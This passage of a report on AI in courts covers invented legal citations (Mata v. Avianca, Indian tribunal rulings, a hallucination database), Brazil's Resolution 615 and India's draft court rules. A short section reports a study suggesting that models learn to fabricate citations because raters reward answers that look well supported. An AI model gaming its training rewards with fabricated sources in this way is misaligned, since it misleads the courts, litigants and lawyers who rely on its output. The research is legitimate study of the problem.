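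The case had less influence on the international text. UNESCO began its research in September 2023, and courts in New Zealand, Canada and the United Kingdom issued guidance that year without a scandal like Colombia's. The examples in the draft's box on generative AI in legal work come from Argentina, the United States, South Africa and Brazil, not Colombia. Colombia's influence came mainly through its experts. Cuba's communications ministry, MINCOM, reports that Gutiérrez was the main author of the final guidelines and that Guzmán was one of 20 outside reviewers. The Cartagena case may have drawn them into the work, but Gutiérrez was already a specialist in the field when he criticised Padilla.

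The final guidelines have 15 principles, two more than the draft. It is too early to know how many courts will adopt them. Paraguay's Supreme Court has approved an AI policy under which tools support people rather than replace them. AI Spectrum India's *Paraguay introduces responsible AI use in judicial system* links the policy to UNESCO's guidelines, but many courts had adopted the principle of supporting people before UNESCO published its draft. Turkey's Council of Higher Education, YÖK (2026), has advertised the guidelines and a free course for judges by UNESCO and the University of Oxford.

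In June 2025 Colombia's government introduced a general AI bill inspired by the EU's AI Act, with risk categories, a national supervisor and penalties. The bill would classify AI in the administration of justice as high-risk. Congress had not passed it by March 2026, so the courts still worked under the Council's rules and the Constitutional Court's rulings.

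## 2023 to 2026: invented citations in courts around the world

In Cartagena, ChatGPT cited a real law that did not support the judge's point, but elsewhere it made up court decisions. Within seven months of its release in November 2022, courts in Brazil, Australia, England and the United States were dealing with material that AI had invented or seemed to have invented, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It lists rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by an AI tool.

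In April 2023 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais for bad-faith litigation over a filing that included a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT. In May an appeal court in Western Australia found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities, perhaps with a chatbot's help. A litigant in Manchester did much the same that month. All three cases came before the New York ruling that made the problem famous.

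Invented citations could spread without publicity because lawyers, litigants and judges in many countries were already using the AI products that produced them. The Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI, by contrast, could influence people abroad only after it became news.

### Why a language model invents cases

A language model generates text piece by piece, based on what is likely to follow the text so far. Citations have a regular form (two parties, a volume, a page, a court, a year), so a model can write a convincing one for a case that does not exist. Small details may show that a citation is invented. In an order that Charlotin quotes, an American federal court wrote that it had found no case between the named parties, that docket numbers in its district have at least four digits, not three, and that no judge there had the initials in the citation.

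*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models for case law without letting them search. The best model scored under 7 out of 100 at finding the right citation. Most gave specific wrong answers instead of declining to answer, and 20 of the 21 had misleading-answer rates above 94% on the tasks that required finding a case.

The usual explanation for invented citations is that the model lacks the right case and produces the most plausible substitute. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises another possibility. Developers train models partly on ratings of their answers, and an answer with a citation looks well supported. A rater who doesn't check can't tell a fake citation from a real one, so the training may reward both. The study compares versions of the same model from different stages of training to distinguish between the two explanations. If the training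 is at fault, better search alone may not solve the problem.

AI tools make fewer errors when they search a legal database before answering. In tests cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), general-purpose models made errors on at least 58% of legal queries, while commercial research tools that search first made errors on 17% to 33%. Those tests predate the newest models.

The fault is also much worse for some countries' law than for others'. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), three freely available models answered questions about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Saudi Arabia's data protection law. In both English and Arabic, their citations were nearly perfect for the EU regulation and mostly wrong for the Saudi law, probably because people have written far more about the EU regulation. A Saudi litigant therefore runs a greater risk than a European one when using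 the same free chatbot.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examines 5,140 citations by 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real rule that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a rule that did not exist. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% right and the weakest model 23.1%. In Cartagena, ChatGPT also cited a real rule that did not support the claim, an error a judge would miss by checking only that the law exists.

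### Mata v. Avianca and the filings that followed

The famous New York case, *Mata v. Avianca*, was a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too.

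On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, and he punished them for standing by the fake opinions as well as for citing them.

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison hoped the story would spread and "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. In 2025, he called that naive. The story did spread, but the mistake became more common. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in Charlotin's database that involve lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. Far more lawyers were using AI by then, so the share of them who made the mistake may even have fallen. But American lawyers could hardly have had a clearer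 warning, since it came from their own courts and concerned a product they all knew. If that warning did so little to prevent the mistake, news of a foreign failure is unlikely to do much more.

Lawyers elsewhere kept making the same mistake. Colombia's Supreme Court found serious irregularities in a lawyer's request to reopen a judgment from Villavicencio. The lawyer admitted that he had used AI to save time and had not checked the result, and the court's civil chamber ruled that he had litigated recklessly. El Cronista, a Buenos Aires newspaper, described the decision in its headline as a ruling against employees who use ChatGPT at work.

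Justiça em Foco's *CREA-RS é condenado por litigância de má-fé após usar IA generativa* (2026) reports that the engineering council of Rio Grande do Sul, a public body that regulates the profession in that Brazilian state, was penalized for bad-faith litigation after using generative AI. A month earlier, a judge in Tocantins had asked for a lawyer to be punished over the use of AI, according to RedeTV!'s *Julgador aponta uso de inteligência artificial e pede punição a advogado* (2026).

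### Invented cases in judges' own decisions

A lawyer's citations face an opponent with a reason to check them. A judge's own research may go unchecked unless somebody appeals.

In an early case, Brazil's CNJ summoned Jefferson Rodrigues, a federal judge in the state of Acre, in November 2023 to explain a ruling that included false details of earlier cases and precedents from ChatGPT. The Star's *Brazil judge investigated for AI errors in ruling* (2023) reports that the authorities called it the first case of its kind in the country. The CNJ's 2020 rules didn't fit the case well because they mostly concerned models that courts build, test and register, not judges' use of public chatbots.

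India has had at least two cases. In one, a trial court in Andhra Pradesh rejected objections to a report on a disputed property in August 2025, relying on four judgments that did not exist. The state's High Court recognised that AI had invented the judgments and cautioned trial courts, but upheld the decision because it agreed with the result. The Supreme Court of India took up the case, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, in February 2026. It barred the trial court from using the report in the meantime and declared that relying on fake judgments was misconduct, not a mere error.

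The other case began in the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai, which handles insolvencies. In August 2024 it allowed Jammu and Kashmir Bank to start insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed a loan. The tribunal cited six authorities. The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) sets out what was wrong with each of them:

| Problem | Number of authorities |
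|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 3 |
| The case exists and the citation is right, but the quoted paragraph is not in it | 2 |
| The citation belongs to a different case, and the quoted paragraph does not exist | 1 |

A clerk who looked up only the six citations would have found real judgments for three of them. The bank told the Supreme Court that its lawyers had cited none of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appeal tribunal then listed all six in its September 2025 ruling without noticing anything wrong.

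Similar signs have appeared in North America, but the cause is less certain. In May 2026 a California appeal court reversed a judgment in *H. C. v. Contreras*. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge in the case as users of AI, but describes the AI use as implied. In March 2026 La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court decision appeared to contain fictitious citations. According to National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication, nobody has established whether AI produced them.

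### What the database counts

The database listed 87 cases in May 2025, according to a count on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog. In December 2025 it listed 712, Ochsner reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

The most detailed breakdown is Vaquill's, from October 2026, when the total was 2,184. The United States accounted for 1,492 of them, or 68%.

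| Who made the error (US entries) | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, including judges, experts and prosecutors | About 20 | 1% |

These numbers are a poor guide to which country has the worst problem. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is strong because American court information is easier to obtain. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. These methods probably favour courts that publish their rulings online, in English or another language his contributors read. Searching one country more closely can turn up more cases. The barrister Matthew Lee, who tracks only British cases, had reached 100 confirmed or suspected ones by late October (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Even American coverage is incomplete, because many state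 trial court decisions never enter a searchable database.

The list also leaves out every invented citation that nobody caught, and it counts a warning the same as a suspension. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate. Charlotin himself doesn't think the number of cases is large. The data are compatible with his view, but also with the gloomier one in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), that the public sees only the cases in which somebody was caught and a court reported it.

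The evidence that shared products spread the fault is also incomplete. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 do not identify the tool. Of the 117 that name one, about 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers. ChatGPT is the tool named most often, but the claim that a handful of products caused most of the cases is partly inferred from what people generally use.

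The count began to fall in 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin credits better models and tools, but an earlier study, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), found no consistent fall in the rate of invented citations across GPT models. It also found that newer models cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones. The study only goes up to GPT-5.1, though, and lawyers now have stronger models. Some of the latest drop may also disappear as Charlotin finds more rulings.

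### How an invented case could become a precedent

In *Mata*, Judge Castel attached one of ChatGPT's fake opinions, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his ruling, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, copied the ruling and loaded the fake opinion as ordinary text. They also added links from its citations to other fake cases. Within days both companies removed the text, replaced it with an image and added warnings.

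A more serious version of this would take several steps. Some have happened.

| Step | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| A model invents a case and somebody relies on it in court | Yes, in many countries |
| A judge prints the case in a ruling, as authority or as a warning | Yes, in India and in *Mata* |
| A higher body repeats it | Yes, in India's company tribunals |
| A legal database presents it as a real case | Yes, for a few days after *Mata* |
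| A court in an unrelated dispute relies on it because an earlier ruling contains it | No documented example seems to exist |
| A new language model learns the case from published rulings | Possible, but hard to detect |

*Varghese* itself has done little damage. UNC Law Library found that by June 2026 only one other court had cited it, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer and used the case to explain the danger of invented citations. American legal databases now put a notice on rulings that discuss invented cases and try not to link the fake citations, but they have sometimes linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation.

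A ruling like the Mumbai tribunal's is more dangerous than *Mata* because it presented invented cases as good law. An editor who can label an opinion that discusses fakes has no reason to label one whose author believed in them. An article in Counsel, the magazine for barristers in England and Wales, raises a related worry about judges who quote invented cases and their false legal principles in full to expose them. Judges could reduce the risk by describing the fake case without reprinting it, but readers would then find it harder to see what went wrong.

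### Sanctions, checks and annulments

Fines are usually small. In Vaquill's count, the median payment (including awards of the other side's costs) in American cases involving lawyers was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000. Courts have often been more severe with lawyers who hid the problem. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In June 2026, another federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and made a similar remark.

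Judges don't always agree on how to respond to invented citations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in the Seventh Circuit in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care. A dissenting judge called the number of wrong and invented citations astonishing and would have imposed a sanction.

Sanctions come after somebody has wasted the court's time. Other rules try to prevent the error:

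| Response | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Colombia's judges must name the AI tool and give their prompts | An honest label does not make the citation correct |
| Verification | Florida requires filings to verify that authorities exist and are accurately cited | A careless person can sign without checking |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions and referrals to the bar | They come late, and small fines may not deter |
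| Annulment | India's Supreme Court set aside both company tribunal rulings | The winning party loses its judgment even if it did nothing wrong |

Verification addresses the cause most directly, since nearly all of these people failed to check their citations. Large firms can do this at little expense, but a litigant without a lawyer may have no subscription to a legal database. Free services help. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes tools that the non-profit Free Law Project offers to anyone. Texas has proposed a rule like Florida's, under which people who sign a filing would vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

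Courts disagree most about whether to annul judgments that rely on invented citations. India's Supreme Court held in July 2026 that such a judgment is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the invented precedents had no effect on the result. This rule is simple to apply, and appeal courts don't have to guess what influenced the judge. But the bank in this case, which had not cited the fake cases and may well have had a good claim, lost an order it had held for almost two years. The Supreme Court expressed no view on the merits and asked the tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks.

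Colombia's Constitutional Court took the opposite approach when it reviewed the Cartagena judgment, asking whether the judge had sound reasons of his own. The Andhra Pradesh High Court also considered the merits despite the invented citations. India's stricter rule makes more sense where the judge's reasoning depends on the invented cases. Applied to Cartagena, it might have taken a correct judgment away from a poor family.

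### The stalled American rules and the foreign footnotes

The United States has by far the most recorded cases but no new federal rule for other countries to copy. In November 2026 the federal judiciary was close to shelving its attempt to write rules for AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The obstacles were the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking compared with the technology, and disagreement over how to define AI. The Fifth Circuit had considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI and decided against it.

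Federal judges can still punish invented citations because an older rule, Rule 11, makes whoever signs a filing responsible for it. That may be why the delay has done so little to slow the sanctions. A duty to check sources also doesn't depend on a definition of AI, so Florida could adopt that duty without settling the argument over the definition.

Courts do sometimes look at foreign cases. The Indian judgment of July 2026 has a long footnote on *Cork v. Smith*, an English case in which the law firm Pinsent Masons gave the High Court a fabricated, AI-written quotation from a statute. When the judge questioned it, the firm sent a misleading explanation, also written by AI. The Indian judges also mention Garfield Law, an AI-driven firm that England's solicitors' regulator approved on the understanding that its system would not propose case law. But the English judge in *Cork* admonished the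 lawyers without annulling a judgment, so the case is an example of the danger rather than a source for India's rule.

Charlotin's database has spread between countries more clearly than any court's rule has. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit used the French lawyer's count to show how common the problem had become among American lawyers. *Mata* has also been cited often, with 289 citations by other courts on Lexis and 265 on Westlaw by June 2026, but those services mainly track American courts.

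## 2023 to 2026: Brazil's second set of rules

In November 2023, Brazil's CNJ questioned a federal judge about precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The same month, it set up a working group to revise its 2020 rules, Resolution 332. The result, the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), replaced those rules and took effect in July 2025. It borrows heavily from European ideas but classifies drafting software, the kind of tool Brazilian courts most wanted, much more leniently than Europe does.

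### Private chatbots and court-built tools

According to Ferrari and colleagues, judges' habits had outgrown the old rules. Many used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on their own subscriptions to summarise files, transcribe hearings, compare witness statements and draft questions, and official courses on the subject filled up quickly. In April 2024, almost a year before the new rules, a judges' school in the state of Paraíba was teaching "Legal Writing with ChatGPT". Older kinds of AI were already common. A 2021 survey cited by the Blavatnik School of Government found them in 47 of the country's 91 courts.

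The Blavatnik School also describes how an invented precedent got into a judgment. This appears to be the November 2023 case, although the school gives the year as 2024. A clerk drafted the ruling with ChatGPT without telling the judge, who signed it. The regional inspectorate found no disciplinary offence and closed the matter, but the CNJ decided to investigate. The outcome is confidential.

Meanwhile, several courts were building or buying generative tools of their own.

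| Tool | Court | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| MARIA | Supreme Court | Summarises justices' votes and the facts of appeals, and drafts first analyses of some petitions |
| Logos | Superior Court of Justice | Drafts rulings and assesses cases |
| ASSIS | Rio de Janeiro state court | Drafts reports and rulings in the judge's own style, and answers questions about the file |
| ChatJT | Labour courts | Helps judges write rulings consistent with labour precedent |
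| APOIA | Any court on the national platform | Summarises files, drafts reports and finds the applicable law |

The Supreme Court's workload explains some of the appeal of AI. By Belli and colleagues' count, the court issued 115,563 opinions in 2024, while the Supreme Court of the United States issued 60. A private company built MARIA after an open tender, under a contract that gives the court the source code and all rights in the system.

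Belli and colleagues are more worried about MARIA than about VICTOR, the Supreme Court's earlier sorting tool. A summary is harder to check than a suggested theme, and even an accurate one leaves out facts that might have changed the judge's view. They also doubt that a supreme court can legitimately adopt reasoning that a private company's software largely produced. The ownership clause only partly addresses this concern, because owning the code does not let a justice see why a summary omitted something.

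### The draft and the final text

The working group included judges, prosecutors, public defenders, lawyers, academics and technical experts. Its 2024 draft, published by the CNJ, was stricter than the final resolution on several points.

| Issue | 2024 draft | Resolution 615 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' private chatbot accounts | Barred unless a new national committee allows them | Allowed, on conditions, where the court offers no suitable tool |
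| AI help in writing a ruling | The ruling must mention it in a footnote | The judge may mention it, and the court's system must log it |
| Breaches | Investigation and, where appropriate, punishment | Monitoring without a disciplinary character |
| Sinapses, the CNJ's AI platform | Courts deposit their AI systems | Courts register them, and may withhold code and data that licences protect |

The final preamble credits a public hearing in September 2024, which the draft's preamble doesn't mention, so the changes probably came after judges and others had commented. Ferrari and colleagues say existing use gave the group "critical input". The final text largely permits what judges were already doing.

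Belli and colleagues call the question of private accounts highly controversial. The main objection is that companies could train their models on litigants' personal data without the litigants knowing. But most Brazilian court records are public, so the companies may be able to get the same data anyway. This doesn't apply to sealed cases, where Resolution 615 forbids outside tools unless the documents are anonymised first or technical safeguards protect the data.

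### What the resolution bans and requires

Article 10 bans four kinds of system. The first prevents human review or leaves the user wholly dependent on its result. The second judges personality or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending, for use in the reasoning of a decision, or profiles people to support rulings in labour cases. The third ranks people by conduct, social situation or personality to assess their claims or testimony. The fourth uses biometric data to recognise emotions.

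In the English version hosted by the Council of Europe, the National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025) limits its ban on predicting reoffending to "the justification of judicial decisions". The draft had no such limit. A judge who consulted a score but never mentioned it might claim to be outside the ban, although that would defeat its purpose. The resolution also drops the 2020 article that discouraged AI in criminal cases generally. Federal judges told the Blavatnik School that they still deliberately keep AI out of criminal decisions, except for peripheral tasks.

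An annex sorts the uses that remain into high and low risk. Ferrari and colleagues also mention a medium level, but the annex has none. These are three of the five high-risk entries, in the English version's words:

- "Assessing the adequacy of evidence and its evaluation" in contested cases
- "Investigating, evaluating, classifying, and interpreting facts as crimes"
- "Formulating conclusive judgments about the application of legal norms or precedents" to specific facts

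A court must register a high-risk system on Sinapses before development begins. Before using the system, the court must document in plain language how it works and take steps against bias. Where technically possible, the court must also use representative data, keep automatic logs and make the results explainable. It must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, repeat the assessment over time and publish the conclusions. The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders have access to the reports. For a low-risk system, the court only has to register basic facts before use and review the system periodically. Courts must report any harmful incident within 72 hours.

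A new national committee on AI can reclassify systems and order audits. Lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society have seats on it, but only its members from the judiciary and the CNJ can vote.

Judges who use a chatbot on a private account must take training, check its output and tell their court about it. They remain fully responsible for the decision. The provider may not train its models on their data without express permission. Private or outside tools may not be used for any purpose that is banned or high-risk.

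Logging is the weakest of these safeguards. A court's own software can record that it drafted a paragraph, but not that a judge pasted in text from a chatbot on a phone. The CNJ therefore depends on judges to report their use of private accounts. APOIA may reduce the problem by giving courts a shared system that includes ChatGPT and Gemini, so that fewer judges have a reason to pay for their own accounts.

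### ASSIS under the classification

Rio de Janeiro's ASSIS shows how a court would apply the annex. The resolution covers ASSIS because the state court answers to the CNJ, but it does not cover the Supreme Court's MARIA.

None of the bans seems to apply to ASSIS, since a judge can rewrite or discard any draft. Summarising a file is low-risk if a person supervises it. Drafting a ruling is also low-risk if the judge finalises the text and the draft follows the judge's instructions, especially on the merits. Telling ASSIS to draft a ruling that grants a claim, with reasons, is therefore low-risk. Uploading the file and asking who should win is high-risk, because ASSIS then has to reach a conclusion on how the law applies.

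The software is identical in both situations, but the court has to classify it before knowing how each judge will use it. The high-risk label could also amount to a ban, because ASSIS uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and the resolution forbids "private or non-judiciary" generative AI for high-risk purposes. It is unclear whether a court's own system counts as private when a company supplies the model. If it does, an impact assessment would not make a high-risk ASSIS lawful, and the court would have to replace the model or limit what the tool does.

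This gives the court a strong reason to classify its drafting tool as low-risk, a decision the court makes itself. The committee can overrule that decision, but only if it learns how judges actually use the tool.

Ferrari and colleagues describe a firmer rule, under which judges may not ask generative AI what they should decide. That matches the ban on using private tools for high-risk purposes, but the annex allows a tool that counts as the judiciary's own to draw conclusions about a case if the court meets the high-risk duties and the judge reviews the result. Colombia's Constitutional Court went further in 2024, when it ruled out asking general chatbots how to resolve a case.

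### What came from Europe

Unlike Resolution 332, which cited a European text in its preamble, Resolution 615 cites no foreign law, although it recommends following international technical standards. Tamer (2025), in *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro*, nevertheless says that Resolution 615 follows foreign models such as the EU AI Act in imposing duties that increase with risk. He traces its ethical principles to the EU's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI. Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom sat on the working group, also say the scheme resembles the Act.

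The draft contains better evidence. It defined an AI system as one that "infers" from data how to generate "prediction, content, recommendation or decision". The whole sentence matches the definition in Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, which Belli and colleagues say is largely based on the EU Act and on a definition by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Another definition in the draft refers to obligations set out in "this Law", although a CNJ resolution is not a law. Somebody evidently copied it from a bill, presumably the same one. At least some of the European wording thus reached the court rules through Brazil's Congress.

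The final text removed the slip and rewrote the definition of AI. The new definition omits the word "infers" and no longer lists predictions among the results, although the resolution's banned uses include predictions. Belli and colleagues consider it narrower than the bill's definition. Someone comparing only the final resolution with the EU Act would see less borrowing than took place.

The list of low-risk uses still closely resembles the Act. It has a counterpart to each of the four conditions that exempt a listed system from the EU's high-risk duties: routine procedural acts, improving or formatting work a person has already done, detecting patterns or deviations in decisions, and preparatory tasks for a high-risk activity. Two drafting groups could have thought of one or two of these independently, but they are unlikely to have matched on all four by coincidence.

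The CNJ then added its own entries for courts, such as anonymising documents, producing statistical reports for judges and transcribing hearings. A responsible person must check each transcript, whereas the European Commission's draft guidance leaves court transcription outside the high-risk duties. Brazil also added a rule that technology contracts must let a court end them if the supplier disobeys Brazilian judicial decisions. Belli and colleagues warn that courts increasingly depend on a few foreign companies, and this rule gives courts some leverage over them.

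The most important difference is how the two sets of rules treat drafting. Brazil reserves the high-risk label for conclusive judgments and lists legal analytics and draft rulings as low-risk, while the EU Act's high-risk entry for justice also covers help with research and interpretation. ASSIS would probably be high-risk in Europe even when the judge had decided the case first, because it also interprets the file. The working group was writing for courts that already had such tools, and a stricter category would have covered several of them.

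Brazil also left out some protections for the people affected. Courts must inform the public that they use AI, but a judge need not mention it in a ruling, and the resolution does not give litigants an equivalent of the EU Act's right to an explanation. A litigant may know that the Rio court has ASSIS but never learn whether it drafted the judgment in their case. The resolution lists contestability, the possibility of questioning an AI result, among its principles, but this is difficult for litigants who have not been told that AI was used.

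Brazil applied its version before the EU. Brazilian courts had until March 2026 to bring existing systems into line, while the EU's high-risk duties for courts start in December 2027. A European ministry that wants to know whether impact assessments work in a busy court could learn more from Brazil, which borrowed the method, than from any EU country.

### Compliance and the general AI bill

There is little experience to learn from so far. The Blavatnik School reported in September 2025 that practitioners found compliance hard to monitor and that the national committee did not yet exist. Under the resolution, the committee is responsible for setting the criteria for classifying risk, writing the audit protocol and publishing a manual on chatbots. Without it, each court was classifying its own tools with no agreed method and nobody to correct its mistakes.

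The resolution contains no penalties, though the committee can refer problems to a body with disciplinary powers, and the general laws on judges' conduct still apply. The lack of penalties may encourage courts to report mistakes, which is a reasonable aim when incident reports are one of the few sources of information. It also means that a court that ignores the registration duty risks little. The resolution also weakens Sinapses because a court that buys a commercial model may register only its name, version and supplier. Other courts can then see that the tool exists but cannot inspect or reuse it.

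Brazil's general AI bill could change the court rules again. The Senate approved PL 2338/2023, which has banned, high-risk and lower-risk categories, in December 2024. It had not become law by September 2025, and Belli and colleagues still treat it as a proposal in their 2026 chapter. They expect it to become the main instrument governing AI in the judiciary once Congress adopts it, and its wider definition of AI to replace the CNJ's. Systems that a court now considers outside the resolution might then come under the law. If the law applies to the whole judiciary, as they expect, it would also cover the Supreme Court's tools, which the CNJ cannot regulate.

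### Who copies Brazil?

The Blavatnik School says that Brazil is taking a leading role in shaping global AI regulation. For courts, there is better evidence that people abroad read Brazil's rules than that they copy them. UNESCO's draft guidelines for courts used the 2020 resolution as an example. The clearest sign of interest in the new resolution is the English translation on the website of the Council of Europe, whose charter inspired Brazil's first rules. The translation is available to officials in dozens of countries, but its publication doesn't show that any of them used it.

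Colombia's court rules of December 2024 also sort uses of AI by how close they come to the decision. The rules came out three months before Resolution 615, so they cannot have copied its final text. The Colombian council could have borrowed from the Brazilian draft, but it credited Colombia's Constitutional Court and UNESCO. The two countries also differ on disclosure, which is compulsory in Colombia but not in Brazil.

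The CNJ's committee may propose cooperation agreements with foreign bodies, but the agreements' stated purpose is to bring the best global practices into Brazil, not to export Brazilian ones. There seems to be no documented agreement under which a foreign court adopted the resolution or one of the generative tools. The tools would be as hard to transfer to another country as VICTOR. The risk annex would be much easier to borrow because it describes ordinary judicial tasks in a few pages and a court could use it without a platform like Sinapses.

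A court that borrowed Brazil's rules from the English translation would end up with slightly different ones. The translation omits the ban on profiling people in labour cases. It also omits the words that require logs only where technically possible, so the duty looks stricter than it is. In the translation, judges with private accounts must report to a local oversight office, not to their own court as in the Portuguese text. The translator may have worked from an earlier version. The Blavatnik School, which links to the translation, repeats the error about the oversight office in its summary of Brazil's rules.

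## 2025 to 2026: India's draft rules and how alike court rules have become

While Brazilian courts were adjusting to their second set of AI rules, India was still writing its first national set. Its Supreme Court had used translation software since 2019 but published draft rules only on 3 June 2026. By then the drafters could draw on European, Brazilian, Chinese and Colombian texts and on UNESCO's guidelines for courts. If early texts set the standard for later ones, India's draft should resemble them.

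### From Kerala to a national draft

The first Indian court rules on AI came from a state court, the High Court of Kerala, which issued a policy in July 2025 for the lower courts it supervises. The policy barred judges from using AI to reach findings or decide cases, and it told courts to record every use. JNU, a university in New Delhi, calls it the only domestic precedent for the national draft. The High Court has also made an AI transcription tool, Adalat AI, compulsory for recording witness statements across the state, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran.

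In November 2025 the Supreme Court's research centre published a white paper on AI in the judiciary. It recommended ethics committees, secure in-house tools, disclosure and audits, and reviewed guidance from other countries. The court's AI Committee, headed by Justice P.S. Narasimha, released the draft rules seven months later. The white paper is therefore the most likely route by which foreign ideas reached the drafters.

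The immediate reason for the draft was domestic. Outlook India's *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained* (2026) connects it to AI-generated fake judgments in Indian proceedings, and The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) adds that such cases had influenced real rulings. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* lists India with France, Austria and Greece among countries whose courts rely on AI, but this comparison doesn't show where the rules came from.

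The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would cover every court, tribunal and adjudicating commission in the country. The draft cites no foreign law, and the only international text it cites is the Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct, a 2002 code of ethics that predates these tools. Any evidence of borrowing must therefore come from the draft's wording or the circumstances.

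### Where the provisions came from

| Provision in the draft | Likeliest source | Evidence of foreign borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | An international definition | Strong, but several texts share it |
| AI only assists judges | Indian law and Kerala's policy | No foreign source needed |
| No outcome by AI alone | Kerala's policy, in a weaker form | Weak |
| No risk scores | American experience | Moderate, from circumstances |
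| Disclosure of AI use | Invented citations in Indian courts | Weak |
| Impact assessment before approval | UNESCO | Moderate, from one term |
| Yearly in-house audits | The white paper | Weak, and foreign advice points the other way |
| Committees in every High Court | The structure of India's courts | No foreign source needed |

India's draft matches international texts most closely in its definition of AI. It describes AI as a "machine-based system" that infers and generates decisions, predictions and recommendations with varying autonomy. The Council of Europe's AI convention, as quoted in CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), has the same elements, as do the EU AI Act and the OECD definition behind Brazil's AI bill. India's wording clearly has international origins, but the match can't show which text it came from.

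The principle that AI only assists judges doesn't need such an explanation. Indian law already gives judicial power to judges, and any court that wanted to keep that power with them would write something similar.

India's draft rules ban AI from deciding cases, but the ban covers only outcomes that rest on an algorithm "alone" or "solely" on AI-generated material. A judge who adds a little reasoning might therefore comply, as under Colombia's rules. The Pioneer reported that the draft strictly forbids using AI for sentencing, but another clause allows advisory output on sentencing if the judge evaluates it independently. Kerala's policy was stricter than the draft. The rules' list of permitted uses does not include drafting rulings, so a tool that does this, like Rio de Janeiro's ASSIS, would need special written approval. Brazil treats much of this drafting as low-risk.

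The ban on risk scoring is the clearest case of a foreign failure shaping India's draft. It covers any score that estimates whether a person will offend, reoffend or fail to appear in court, and the draft also bans scoring the credibility of witnesses. American courts use such risk scores in bail and sentencing, and COMPAS made them notorious. No Indian court seems to have used them, so a domestic scandal can't explain the ban. The drafters also didn't copy the nearest foreign wording. India's ban applies "for any purpose" in court, while Brazil's covers scores used in the reasoning of a decision and the EU's covers only predictions of crime based purely on profiling or personality.

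A neighbouring clause forbids using AI for surveillance or continuous monitoring of judges unless a law authorises it. This would rule out something like the Chinese alerts sent to supervisors when a judge departs from the software's recommendation. The clause may be a reaction to China, but concern for judicial independence would be enough to explain it. The draft also permits tools for "court performance assessment" without explaining how that differs from monitoring.

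Under the disclosure rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a filing must attach a certificate saying so, and courts must inform the parties when AI materially assists with their case. Colombia and UNESCO had similar ideas earlier, but India's own problem with fake precedents is enough to explain the rule. The draft would also create an AI Content Verification Authority to set standards for checking generated material, which seems to have no foreign model. Yet the official responsible for an AI tool may skip verification if they record their reasons in writing, a strange exception in rules prompted by unchecked citations.

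Before approving a tool, a court would need a "Technical and Ethical Impact Assessment" covering the tool's training data, risks of bias and made-up output, security and explainability. The draft separately defines "Ethical Impact Assessment", which is UNESCO's name for its own method, whereas the EU Act's assessment covers "fundamental rights". Another possible sign of borrowing is a clause on supplier contracts that requires documents for all "High-Risk AI Tools", a term the draft never defines. The term appears to be left over from a text with risk categories, perhaps the EU Act, but it was so common by 2026 that it is weak evidence of borrowing.

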